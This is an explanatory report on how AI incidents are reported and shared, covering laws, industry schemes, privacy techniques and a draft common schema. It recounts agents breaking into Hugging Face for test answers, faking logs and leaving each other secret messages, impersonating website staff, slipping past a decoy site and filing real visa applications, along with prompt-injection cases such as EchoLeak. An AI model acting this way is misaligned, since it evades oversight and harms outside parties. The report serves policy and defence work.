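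- The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring.
- It does so outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour.
- It does so in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the breach "did not meet the threshold". The agency later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

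When Arnold and Llerena went through the conditions in July, they could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, and Snow's testimony came too early to settle that. In late August, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that found the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. That looks a lot like deceiving the developer. The second condition is probably met as well, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception.

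The third condition is harder to satisfy. The breach caused limited financial damage and no injuries, while SB 53 uses "catastrophic risk" for events on the scale of 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. Snow may therefore have been right about the law. But the evidence on deception became public only because OpenAI chose to give investigators access. Arnold and Llerena similarly complain that a company has to know how serious an incident is before the duty to report applies, even though reporting is meant to establish that.

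That month, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

#### Why OpenAI notified the EU

OpenAI did report the breach to the AI Office, the European Commission's department for AI. Fischer and Presta doubt that the AI Act required this, because the Act's definition of a serious incident covers death and injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding.

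The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, and OpenAI has signed it. The code gives developers five days to send an initial report on such a breach, two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. Signatories agree to describe the chain of events and its root cause, and to send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. These commitments probably explain why the same breach led to a report in Brussels but not in Sacramento.

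The Commission already had an official template for these reports. The AI Office nevertheless judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. A template can include a field for the root cause of an incident, but it can't make a company investigate thoroughly or reveal everything it finds.

### What companies share by choice

The leading developers already have a private channel. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* describes an agreement that the industry body's members signed in March 2025. So far only six companies take part: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They exchange three kinds of information:

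- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards
- threats, such as the people trying to break into or manipulate models, and their methods
- worrying capabilities, such as skill at hacking or at developing biological weapons

The agreement also limits how recipients may use the information. If Anthropic reports a jailbreak, Google DeepMind may use it to train a filter or test its own models, but not for commercial purposes unrelated to safety.

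The Forum says the first year of sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms. It gives no examples or figures, so outsiders can't judge how much the members exchange or whether OpenAI warned the other five about its agents before July. The Forum plans to admit more developers and is exploring ways to share with governments. The agreement doesn't cover hospitals or pharmacies that rent the members' models.

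MITRE's AI incident sharing scheme is open to more organisations. Anyone can submit a report, and a group of trusted contributors receives anonymised versions. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre, like those in the health and space industries, to share AI security warnings among operators of critical infrastructure.

#### Epoch AI and Trajectory Labs

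Some organisations simply publish what happened. In October 2026 Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI models, gave several agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the website of Epoch AI, a research group. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) describes three events in which agents probed the site and impersonated its staff, but did not get any private data.

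Trajectory Labs also published a report, summarised in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026). The company redirected the agents to a copy of the website, but the agents twice recognised the copy and returned to the real site. Trajectory Labs admitted that supervision had lapsed while a manager was on medical leave.

That detail could help anyone who runs similar tests, because it shows that a safeguard depended on one person being at work. A record made up only of fixed fields would probably have left it out. Epoch AI concluded from the episode that companies testing AI should get consent beforehand, monitor the test while it runs, and report fully afterwards.

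No law required either report. Neely argues that each organisation published because it could be certain the other would. That is plausible, but it would not apply to an incident that only one organisation knows about. Both organisations also stood to gain a reputation for openness, and two reports are a small sample.

#### Reports by outsiders

Volunteers have found other incidents by searching the web for traces that agents left. In early September, Reuters reported that thousands of agents, which it believed to be OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers to a timed test. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers soon found more sites like it.

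The research organisation Transluce publishes some of these findings on its public *Incident Investigations* page. One entry from October describes possible agent activity in searches of historical newspapers, but lists the model and its operator as unknown. In a shared schema, the volunteer would have to leave the fields for both blank.

### New government schemes

In October Anthropic disclosed that one of its models, asked to fill in a practice copy of a US government form, had found the real form online and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force, named after the administration's term for advanced AI, then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and quickly remedy any harm. A few days later the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report incidents to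 federal officials. But at the end of November Fischer and Presta found that no federal law clearly required companies to report breakouts.

The day after Michael's appointment, three federal agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) published voluntary guidance called *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It sets out ten practices, and the last three are to coordinate with the people affected, notify the government and share information publicly.

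The guidance introduces the term "control incident" for significant actions that an agent takes without instruction and that compromise its operator's controls. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The guidance also defines near misses and, as Hoefer describes, offers channels for reporting them to the agencies. Under the guidance, companies should keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, and should establish the root cause before restarting the agents.

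The visa applications would probably count as a control incident. The pharmacy's overdose would not, because the definition from NIST, NSA and CISA excludes actions that an adversary directed, and somebody had planted the instruction that the chatbot followed. A pharmacy that reported only what meets this definition would leave out the overdose, the only incident in which a child went to hospital.

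On 28 October, Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed a voluntary pilot in which governments, businesses and other users of AI would report serious failures and near misses across borders, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). Wong argued that most information about the safety of advanced models comes from their developers, who may never hear of failures that users encounter.

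Participants would first agree on categories of incident and the details to record, and then look for secure ways to exchange reports. Wong's pilot would therefore test the case for a common format fairly directly. But Finland and Norway, which hosted the meeting, promised only that experts would hold further talks. In their statement, they gave no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot.

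### Why reports come late

If the lack of a format were the main obstacle, companies should have lost time deciding how to write their reports. The delays that became public in 2026 had other causes:

| Incident | Delay | Reason for the delay, or what ended it |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal | A month between discovery and telling the government | OpenAI wanted to finish its own investigation |
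| Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test | Nearly two months before Google told the public | *The Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment |
| An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the police | About two months before Anthropic noticed | Anthropic's own review found it |
| Agents used the German wiki in May | About four months before the public heard | Reuters reported it |

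OpenAI notified the Australian government by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI could have found a better address in a directory like ETSI's, but a schema would have saved a few hours at most. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have sent its preliminary findings sooner.

A common format could save more work when a company has to report the same incident several times. From January, a developer might have to notify California, New York, Illinois and the AI Office about one incident. SB 53 allows California to designate federal rules or guidance at least as strict as its own, and a developer that follows them counts as complying with the state's reporting duty. If other governments did the same, one record could satisfy several of them. This would reduce the work for companies that already have to report, but it would not give other companies a reason to start.

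#### Thresholds, liability and reputation

The state laws have produced so little information because their thresholds are high. But the thresholds can't explain why a company keeps quiet about an incident it is free to disclose, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all published cases that SB 53 did not cover.

Liability is a more general deterrent. Hoefer notes that a candid report covers what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to establish. Fischer and Presta think that companies are mostly not legally responsible when their agents hack somebody, because the main American computer crime law requires proof of intent. But according to Merken and Scarcella, prosecutors could still argue that a company knowingly or recklessly allowed a crime. A report showing that engineers had seen earlier warnings would support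 that argument.

California protects reports from public records requests, but the reporting section of SB 53 doesn't stop the state from using them against the sender. The federal Act of 2015 restricts such use of the cyber threat information it covers. After OpenAI went public about Hugging Face, California's attorney general announced an investigation. Arnold and Llerena warn that as long as reporting is voluntary, the companies that reveal the most will attract the most scrutiny.

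The investigation doesn't seem to have stopped other companies from disclosing incidents. Liability may have more effect on what a report contains than on whether a company discloses at all. OpenAI allowed METR and Redwood Research to study 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular behaviour in May. The researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. OpenAI may have had reasons other than liability for those limits, but the limits excluded much of what a plaintiff would look for.

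Competition law is probably a smaller obstacle, at least for large companies. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum are rivals but found a legal structure that lets them exchange information without breaking antitrust law. A small developer without specialist lawyers might find this harder, and could benefit more from a standard legal agreement than from a shared data format.

Concern for its reputation can lead a company to either hide or disclose an incident. Google had little to gain from announcing that Gemini had hacked three companies until a newspaper was about to report it. Once somebody else knows about an incident, the company usually looks better if it gives its own account. Disclosure is therefore least likely when nobody outside the company has noticed the incident, as with most near misses.

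The lack of investigation seems to be the most important obstacle, because it comes before all the others. A company can't disclose an incident it hasn't found, or fill in a field for the cause until somebody has worked out the cause. Companies also differ in their practice, or at least in what they publish about it. The Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded that OpenAI had formal plans for responding to AI safety incidents, but found no information about a framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind.

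### Whether recipients would act

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists several uses for incident reports: preventing repeat incidents, discovering new risks, checking whether safeguards work and pricing insurance. Each use needs a different recipient, but most current laws send reports only to a government office.

In California, the Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The law does not mention passing them to other developers or to customers. From January 2027 the office will produce an annual summary with anonymised totals, which must omit anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. A competitor whose model had the same fault as one already reported might have to wait a year for any sign of it.

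The EU's rules have a similar gap, since they do not require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry. Arnold and Llerena point out that some American state laws even restrict officials from passing on companies' assessments of risks from internal models. They find this odd, because the federal government is better placed than a state agency to handle a national security threat.

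People have acted more visibly on public reports. Developers searched their own records after OpenAI's announcement, and volunteers searched the web after the Reuters story. Arnold and Llerena say that outside experts, including employees of competing developers, raised many of the most useful questions about the Hugging Face breach within days.

But these were dramatic events that were already in the news, so they are little evidence of whether anyone would read the thousandth report of a chatbot's bad advice. The American government's indicator exchange, AIS, distributed millions of records that recipients often found too sparse to use, and AI reports could have the same problem. A common format would help most with routine records like these, because a program could then sort and count them even if nobody has time to read each one.

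### What would make companies report more

In September 2026 Zaheed Kara of GovAI, a think tank, made seven recommendations in GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*:

1. Extend compulsory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to establish whose agent was responsible.
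5. Specify which data developers must keep.
6. Try out "safe harbours", which give some protection to companies that report early and candidly.
7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them, and see that lessons reach the rest of the industry.

None of the seven is a common format, but two of them would make one much more useful. Better ways to trace agents would let Transluce's volunteers fill in the model and operator, and rules on data would ensure that a developer still had the logs needed to describe what happened.

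American aviation has had a safe harbour since 1976. Pilots can report their own mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator generally can't use such a report to punish a pilot, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. Pilots mostly describe events in their own words, and NASA's analysts then sort the reports into standard categories, so the recipient does most of the work of applying the common format.

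A pilot who reports a near miss risks losing their licence, and the protection removes most of that risk. An AI developer also worries about lawsuits, customers and its share price, which a promise from one regulator wouldn't affect. Removing the developer's name from a report may not help much either when only a handful of companies could have trained the model. An air traffic controller or another crew has often seen a pilot's mistake, whereas a developer may be the only one with the logs of an incident.

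Still, the separation between NASA and the regulator would be easy to copy. In California, the attorney general can both pass on reports and investigate the companies that sent them, which is nearly the opposite arrangement.

#### The case against broader duties

The Frontier Model Forum opposes broad definitions of a reportable incident. It argues that they would make serious cases hard to find among trivial ones, and that companies would interpret vague wording differently, making their reports impossible to compare. It would leave most near misses to voluntary sharing. It also warns against linking voluntary sharing to mandatory reporting, because companies would tell other developers less about a weakness if doing so triggered a duty to tell a regulator.

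The Forum's members have an interest in keeping any new duties narrow, since they would have to comply with them, but the worry about volume is reasonable. Anthropic's first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which yielded only four incidents. If a law defined a near miss as any sign that a model might have reached the internet, one company could send a state agency more reports in a day than the agency could review.

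The point about linked systems is also awkward for supporters of a common format. The easier it is for an industry group to forward a record to a regulator, the more carefully a company's lawyers will read the record before sharing it with the group.

Arnold and Llerena think a wide reporting duty is acceptable if each report is short. Companies could send a brief notice while they are still dealing with an incident and a full account later, or report less urgent events at regular intervals. Governments could also let companies combine and anonymise reports. These measures answer the Forum's objection that tight deadlines force companies to guess at causes, but they do less to reduce the volume of reports.

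In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) also treat how to sort incident reports as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. Sorting requires people who can tell a serious report from a trivial one, and the Forum agrees with Arnold and Llerena that governments need to build that capacity as they widen the duty to report.

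## What a shared record can leak and how to limit it

A lawyer reviewing the pharmacy chain's incident record before its release would probably start by removing names, but much of the risk would remain. The record shows that the chatbot obeys text hidden in customer reviews. That information would help other pharmacies protect themselves, but it would also help someone attack them.

Whether a detail is a leak depends on who receives it and what harm they could do with it. The model developer's engineers could read the boy's age without harming him, but a neighbour who saw it next to "Leeds" and "3 March" might identify his family.

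### Six kinds of leak

| What leaks | Example | Who could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | The mother's conversation about her son's fever | Neighbours, employers, fraudsters |
| Trade secrets | The instructions the chain wrote for its chatbot | Competitors |
| Unpatched flaws | Version 2.3 of the plug-in passes invisible text to the model | Attackers |
| Dangerous knowledge | A transcript in which a model explains how to make a toxin | Anyone who wants to make it |
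| Test questions | The 200 questions about doses | Developers, who may train on them by accident |
| The reporter's identity | The name of an employee who reported the chatbot | An employer who wants to punish them |

Some of these risks last longer than others. The plug-in's weakness stops being sensitive once every shop has installed version 2.4, but instructions for making a toxin stay dangerous. Test questions have to stay secret for as long as anyone uses the test. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in the training of about half of 31 models.

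Publishing only some of the test questions offers limited protection. ISED points out that a developer can use the published questions to generate similar ones for training, so evaluators would have to withhold a large share of the test.

Some fields carry several of these risks at once:

| Field | What it can leak |
|---|---|
| Free-text description | Any of the six |
| Transcript | Any of the six |
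| Date, country and industry | Identity of the victim or reporter, in combination with other fields |
| Model name and version | Reporter's identity; which systems still have a flaw |
| Instructions and settings | Trade secrets |
| Tools and permissions | Trade secrets; useful targets for attackers |
| Steps to reproduce | Unpatched flaws; dangerous knowledge |
| Individual questions and answers | Test questions; dangerous knowledge |
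| Submitter | Reporter's identity |
| File names and server addresses | Reporter's identity |

The last row is easy to overlook. When UK AISI let an AI agent explore its own environment, the agent identified the organisation from domain names and security certificates, and also inferred the operator's full name. A transcript of an agent's work can contain the same details.

### How harmless fields identify someone

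*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that postcode, date of birth and sex are enough to single out 87% of Americans. This is less surprising given that 30,000 postal areas, 29,000 possible birth dates and two sexes produce about 1.7 billion combinations, several for every resident.

Matching such details to a name used to take a skilled person hours. Lermen and colleagues removed names and links from the profiles of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, and gave an AI agent a summary of each profile. The agent correctly identified 226 of the users and was wrong about 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. All of these users had linked to their LinkedIn pages, so they had made little effort to hide and were probably easier to find than most.

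The interviews Anthropic published with 125 scientists about how they use AI are a closer parallel to incident reports. Anthropic had removed names and other direct identifiers, but the scientists described their work in detail. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) linked six of 24 interviews to specific published works. Lermen and colleagues later identified nine of 33 scientists, but they had to judge the matches by hand, so the exact number is uncertain.

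Ordinary chats seem to give less away. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 30 masked ChatGPT conversations from their own research group, and it named one person. The mother's conversation with the pharmacy's chatbot might not identify her unless she or a local newspaper had also written about her son's night in hospital.

An analyst can also identify somebody without meaning to. Ko and colleagues gave Claude 4.5 pairs of datasets, one of them anonymous, and asked for routine analysis, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. In 77% of cases, the model also worked out which anonymous record belonged to a person in the other dataset. An instruction to protect privacy reduced this to 7% and made the model's analysis slightly worse. Anyone who uses an AI agent to compare incident records with news stories should probably include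 such an instruction.

#### Counting the candidates

Suppose an industry body publishes an anonymous record of an incident, with the date, the type of tool the agent was using and the model's capability level. Suppose also that half of all possible senders were running agents on that date, half use that type of tool, and a quarter have a model at that level. If the three fields are independent, one sender in 16 matches all of them (1/2 × 1/2 × 1/4). With n possible senders, the expected number of matches besides the actual sender is (n − 1)/16.

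| Possible senders | Number | Expected number of others that match | Chance that nobody else matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers in the Frontier Model Forum's agreement | 6 | 0.3 | 72% |
| Widely used AI agent products | 30 | 1.8 | 15% |
| Pharmacies in a sector centre | 400 | 25 | Practically zero |

The figure of 30 comes from *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of such products. From the same three fields, a reader could usually identify a frontier developer but would have trouble identifying a pharmacy. Real developers resemble one another more than this calculation assumes, which makes them harder to identify. But their rivals have inside knowledge and can at least rule themselves out.

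METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes two incidents that companies shared anonymously during an assessment in early 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) lists the participants as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A reader can therefore narrow the source of each incident to four companies, and an employee who can rule out their own company can narrow it to three. METR let the companies redact or anonymise non-public information, and it left out some details that supported its main claims. It mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions.

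A victim is easier to hide, because far more companies could be the one harmed. The AI Incident Database's *ai evaluation organizations* page links to incidents in which Claude models compromised real companies during tests, and lists the companies only as unidentified. But one entry describes a security company that installed a malicious package from PyPI, a public library of Python software, which gives outsiders a clue to its identity.

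### Redaction, coarse categories and minimum group sizes

Redaction deletes or masks the sensitive parts of a record, which a label such as TLP:AMBER leaves in place. It works best on details with a fixed form, such as email addresses, which software can find fairly reliably. It fails when the identifying information is spread through the text, as in the interviews with scientists. Deleting more can also remove information that recipients need. If the pharmacy cut every mention of children, recipients wouldn't know to test other chatbots on children's doses.

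Another option is to replace exact values with coarser ones, such as "England" for Leeds or "first quarter" for 3 March. A repository can go further and publish only groups that contain a minimum number of records, say five.

Small collections rarely meet that minimum. Suppose a repository receives 60 reports a year and groups them by month, three types of tool and four capability levels. The 144 groups would average 0.4 reports each, so almost nothing could be published. If the repository dropped the capability level and used quarters instead of months, it would have 12 groups averaging five reports each. Nearly half of them would probably still fall below the minimum, because chance would spread the reports unevenly.

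Groups that are large enough can also leak:

- All five reports might come from one company, so the repository should count companies rather than reports. But with only six frontier developers, it could then publish only problems that nearly all of them had reported.
- If all five reports in a group have the same cause, anyone who knows that a certain pharmacy is in the group learns what went wrong there.
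- If the total for hidden instructions rises from 12 to 13 on the day a pharmacy is known to have reported, the change reveals what it reported.
- A competitor could submit four invented reports and wait for the group to appear. The fifth report would then be the real one.

The last trick is a Sybil attack, in which one party pretends to be many. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a company could submit carefully written reports under many identities to learn about a competitor's incident from published totals.

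### Hashing

A sender can replace a sensitive value with its hash, so that recipients can check whether two records contain the same value without seeing it. Although the hash can't be reversed directly, anyone can try to recover the value by hashing every possible value and looking for a match.

This makes hashing a poor way to hide a value when there are few possibilities. An NHS number, which identifies a patient in England, has ten digits, but the last is calculated from the others. That leaves at most a billion numbers, which a good graphics card can hash in about a second. An ordinary laptop could hash every model name in the Every Eval Ever database almost instantly. If an institute published the hash of its score on a test of 200 questions, a reader would need at most 201 guesses to find the score.

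Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents outsiders from guessing. But everyone who wants to match records then needs the key, and anyone with the key can guess again. A hub could keep the key and do all the matching, but the senders would then have to trust it.

Hashes do work well for long, unpredictable files. A government institute could safely publish the hash of a full set of transcripts, because nobody could guess thousands of pages exactly.

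### Differential privacy

Differential privacy adds random noise to published statistics so that readers can't tell with much confidence whether a particular report is in the data. Adding or removing one report can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε (epsilon) is a parameter that sets the strength of the protection. That factor is 2.7 when ε = 1 and 1.1 when ε = 0.1, so a smaller ε gives better protection.

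For a count that one report changes by at most 1, the usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away on both sides. Its standard deviation is:

√2/ε

| ε | Standard deviation | Range of published results for a true count of 3 | Range for a true count of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0 to 6 | 2,997 to 3,003 |
| 0.1 | 14 | −27 to 33 | 2,970 to 3,030 |

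The ranges cover 95% of results. At ε = 0.1 the noise is much larger than a count of three, and even at ε = 1 a reader could hardly tell three incidents from none. The same noise makes almost no difference to a count of 3,000.

These amounts of noise protect only a single report. If one developer can contribute up to 20 reports, hiding whether that developer is in the data takes 20 times as much noise, with a standard deviation of 28 at ε = 1 and 283 at ε = 0.1. If the repository kept the single-report noise at ε = 1, the developer's presence could change the probability of a published result by a factor of up to e^20, or nearly 500 million, which is practically no protection. The repository would also have to cap the number of reports it counts from each developer, which would discard data from the developers with the most incidents.

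Publishing more tables weakens the protection too. If the repository counts the same reports by country, by industry and by tool, the ε values for the three tables add up. To keep the total at 1, it could give each table an ε of 1/3, which raises the standard deviation of the noise to 4.2.

Differential privacy might suit a public collection of many thousands of chatbot complaints, but it is a poor fit for data from a handful of frontier developers. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the added noise can hide rare combinations of categories. Those may include new kinds of failure, which readers most need to hear about. Even an exact count would not help an engineer repair the pharmacy's chatbot.

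### Computing on data without handing it over

Secure joint computation lets several organisations calculate a result without showing one another their data. Suppose three pharmacy chains, A, B and C, had 4, 7 and 2 near misses and want to know only the total. Each splits its number into three random pieces that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the others:

| | Piece for A | Piece for B | Piece for C | Adds up to |
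|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's number | 15 | −20 | 9 | 4 |
| B's number | −6 | 11 | 2 | 7 |
| C's number | 30 | −8 | −20 | 2 |
| Total of the pieces | 39 | −17 | −9 | 13 |

Each chain adds up the pieces in its own column and announces the total. The three totals add up to 13, and no chain has seen another's number.

The total can still reveal one chain's number. If A and B share their numbers with each other, they can subtract both from 13 to find C's. The method also can't show whether the chains used the same definition of a near miss.

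#### Secure hardware

An enclave is a protected part of a computer. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the computer's owner should be unable to read it. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign a hash of the software it is running. Both parties check this signature before sending their data, so they would notice if somebody had changed the software.

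In 2024 Anthropic, the UK's AI institute and the non-profit OpenMined tried this with GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of public biology questions in place of real secrets. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that the evaluation took under two hours once everything was in the enclave. Anthropic and the institute could each approve or refuse any computation.

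A trial with real secrets followed in 2026. In August, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside evaluators had tested one of Google's Gemini models in an enclave. Trask and colleagues identify the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, an American research institute, used unpublished questions about weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm from MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks. No model had processed those questions before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions.

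OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a pilot in which the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers. Trask and colleagues give no scores, so the pilot is evidence that the procedure can work but not that the model is safe.

Legal agreements and the review of each side's code caused more difficulty than speed did. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing time below 5%, citing NVIDIA, which makes the chip. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) gives under 7% for a small model and almost none for a larger one.

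The pilot also required more trust in Google than the method is meant to need. Under the plan, either side could hide parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts used only approved functions that can't send data out of the enclave. But Gemini relied on proprietary functions that would have taken too much work to replace, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not check all the code. Google's own services also signed and verified the report on what software was running.

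An enclave protects data from a cloud provider only if the provider doesn't collude with the chip's manufacturer, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* adds that the provider must guard the hardware against physical attacks. The cloud provider here was Google, which also owned the model, so the arrangement protected AVERI less against a determined Google than an independent cloud would have. It probably still did a good deal to keep the questions from ending up in training data by accident.

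The approach could also be useful for incident records. For example, an investigator could learn how many of a developer's transcripts contain a certain hidden instruction without reading the transcripts. Beers and Toner describe a simpler version from 2023, in which outside researchers sent code to the video platform Dailymotion. The company reviewed and ran the code, and the researchers received the results without seeing the underlying data. But Dailymotion could refuse any question, and a developer with the same power might refuse the most important one.

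Several organisations want to take this work further. NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect the assets of both developers and data owners. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues consulted more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts. These experts ranked information and incident sharing second in importance and secure hardware of this kind fourth. Some of the paper's authors work for companies that could profit from its recommendations.

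### Reproducing an incident and protecting its details

To repeat an incident, an investigator needs the exact inputs, the model version and the settings, which are often the details that the sender most wants to keep private. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, suggest putting some of this information in the report and having the developer keep the rest for investigators:

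| | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Redacted or non-sensitive parts of the logs | All inputs, outputs and reasoning text |
| System | Exact version, links to public documents, non-sensitive settings | Training methods, records of changes, the code around the model |
| Tools | Names, versions and what they let the agent do | What the agent did with them, and any errors |

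Ezell and colleagues illustrate the need for the second column with EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal confidential data. Public notices described what happened but not why the assistant followed the instructions. The researchers say investigators would need the email, the assistant's reasoning and the history of Microsoft's defences to find that out. Without this information, outsiders can't tell whether the fix was adequate.

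The developer also has to keep the logs long enough. In 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements to store nothing. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that even the six-month minimum in the EU's AI Act may be too short if an attacker slowly plants false information in an agent's memory. But keeping complete logs for longer also increases the amount of data a thief could take.

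#### Categories or narrative

Pustozerova and colleagues recommend that standardised reports avoid narrative text and use categories broad enough that each contains enough reports. Personal details are most likely to slip through in free text, and a person can check a menu choice for sensitive information much faster than a page of prose.

But the narrative often contains the cause. Ezell and colleagues cite two accidents involving the same model of self-driving car. In one, the car responded badly to unexpected braking, and in the other, it misread a stop sign. A broad classification could record both as collisions that caused physical injury because of unfamiliar conditions, even though engineers would have to fix a different problem in each. Sidhu and colleagues consider it an open problem whether categories can cover every incident without overlapping and still be specific enough to be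 informative.

Pustozerova and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and suggest that the level of detail could depend on whether a report is for the public, for reproducing the incident or for a court. Categories are clearly better for public statistics, but `hidden_instruction` is too vague for anyone who has to repair a chatbot.

The pharmacy could instead write a short account of the cause: "White text in a customer review reached the model, which treated it as an instruction." This leaves out the family, but another shop would still know what to look for. Trajectory Labs could have written "Supervision depended on one person, who was absent", which keeps most of the lesson but omits the manager's medical leave. But somebody has to write these accounts and check that they are harmless and accurate.

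Rewriting doesn't help when the cause is dangerous. If a certain prompt gets past the safeguards of several models, a description clear enough to help a defender may also be enough for an attacker. ISED advises evaluators to send such findings securely to developers or government institutes and to keep them out of public reports.

### Attacks on the repository

A repository of unpatched flaws is an obvious target for attackers. In 2015 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, disclosed that an attacker had broken into its bug database and had probably used one of the bugs against Firefox users. Collections of test questions are also targets, including for AI agents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to a test.

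Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping full transcripts with the organisations that produced them, which limits what a thief can steal from the repository. But a developer could then lose or alter the evidence about its own failure. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an agent might also change its logs to hide what it had done, and that attackers who know the reporting rules could design attacks that the reports would not capture.

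They also warn that someone could deliberately cause an incident at a company that has to report it, then read the company's secrets in the report. For example, a competitor could attack the pharmacy's chatbot, hoping the chain would publish the chatbot's instructions when explaining the incident. Repositories can reduce this risk by asking senders to keep sensitive evidence but leave it out of the report.

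A report can also carry an attack on the software that reads it. The pharmacy's record might quote the sentence that somebody planted in the syrup review, and if the repository uses a language model to sort reports, the model will read that sentence. This instruction would probably do little harm there because it concerns doses. But an attacker could submit a report with an instruction to mark every other report as trivial or to include confidential records in the next public summary. Telling the model to ignore such instructions may not be enough, so it is safer to give it access to only one report at a time and no means of publishing.

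## What a common schema for AI incidents and evaluations would contain

The pharmacy chain has a test result, a flaw and an incident that all concern the same weakness. Without extensions, no existing format can record all three, link them, and limit the boy's details to readers who need them. A schema that did this could mostly reuse parts of existing formats. The design below combines those parts in a new way, and no standards body has adopted or tested it.

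### Requirements

#### Identifiers

Every record needs an identifier. CVE spread because everyone could refer to a vulnerability by the same number, whereas AICIE has no field to connect two reports of one breach. The identifier should preferably be random, because one with a meaning can leak information. For example, `PHARM-2026-0017` reveals the industry and suggests that the sender filed 17 reports that year. EEE recommends building identifiers from the names of the test and the model, which would reveal an unreleased model. GCVE identifiers begin with the issuer's number, so a hub would have to issue the identifiers for anonymous reports.

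An identifier should also identify an item itself, not its position in a list. In the product-matching test that Batzner and colleagues reran, all 1,000 question numbers matched even though the questions were different. Only hashes of the questions' contents revealed the mismatch.

#### Model and system versions

A record should name both the model and the application built on it, with a version for each. Developers need the application's version to repair a fault, but Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, found that neither the AI Incident Database nor the AIAAIC Repository had a field for it. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), AI behaviour depends closely on the deployment context, data and model components, and updating the data or retraining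 the model can cause problems.

Senders won't always know which version of a model they used. Only some developers put a date in a model's name, and a customer may request `gpt-4o-mini` and get answers from `gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18`. EEE's converter for Inspect AI takes the fuller name from the answers when it can. Otherwise the date of use is the best substitute, since the developer can look up which version it was running that day.

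#### Record type

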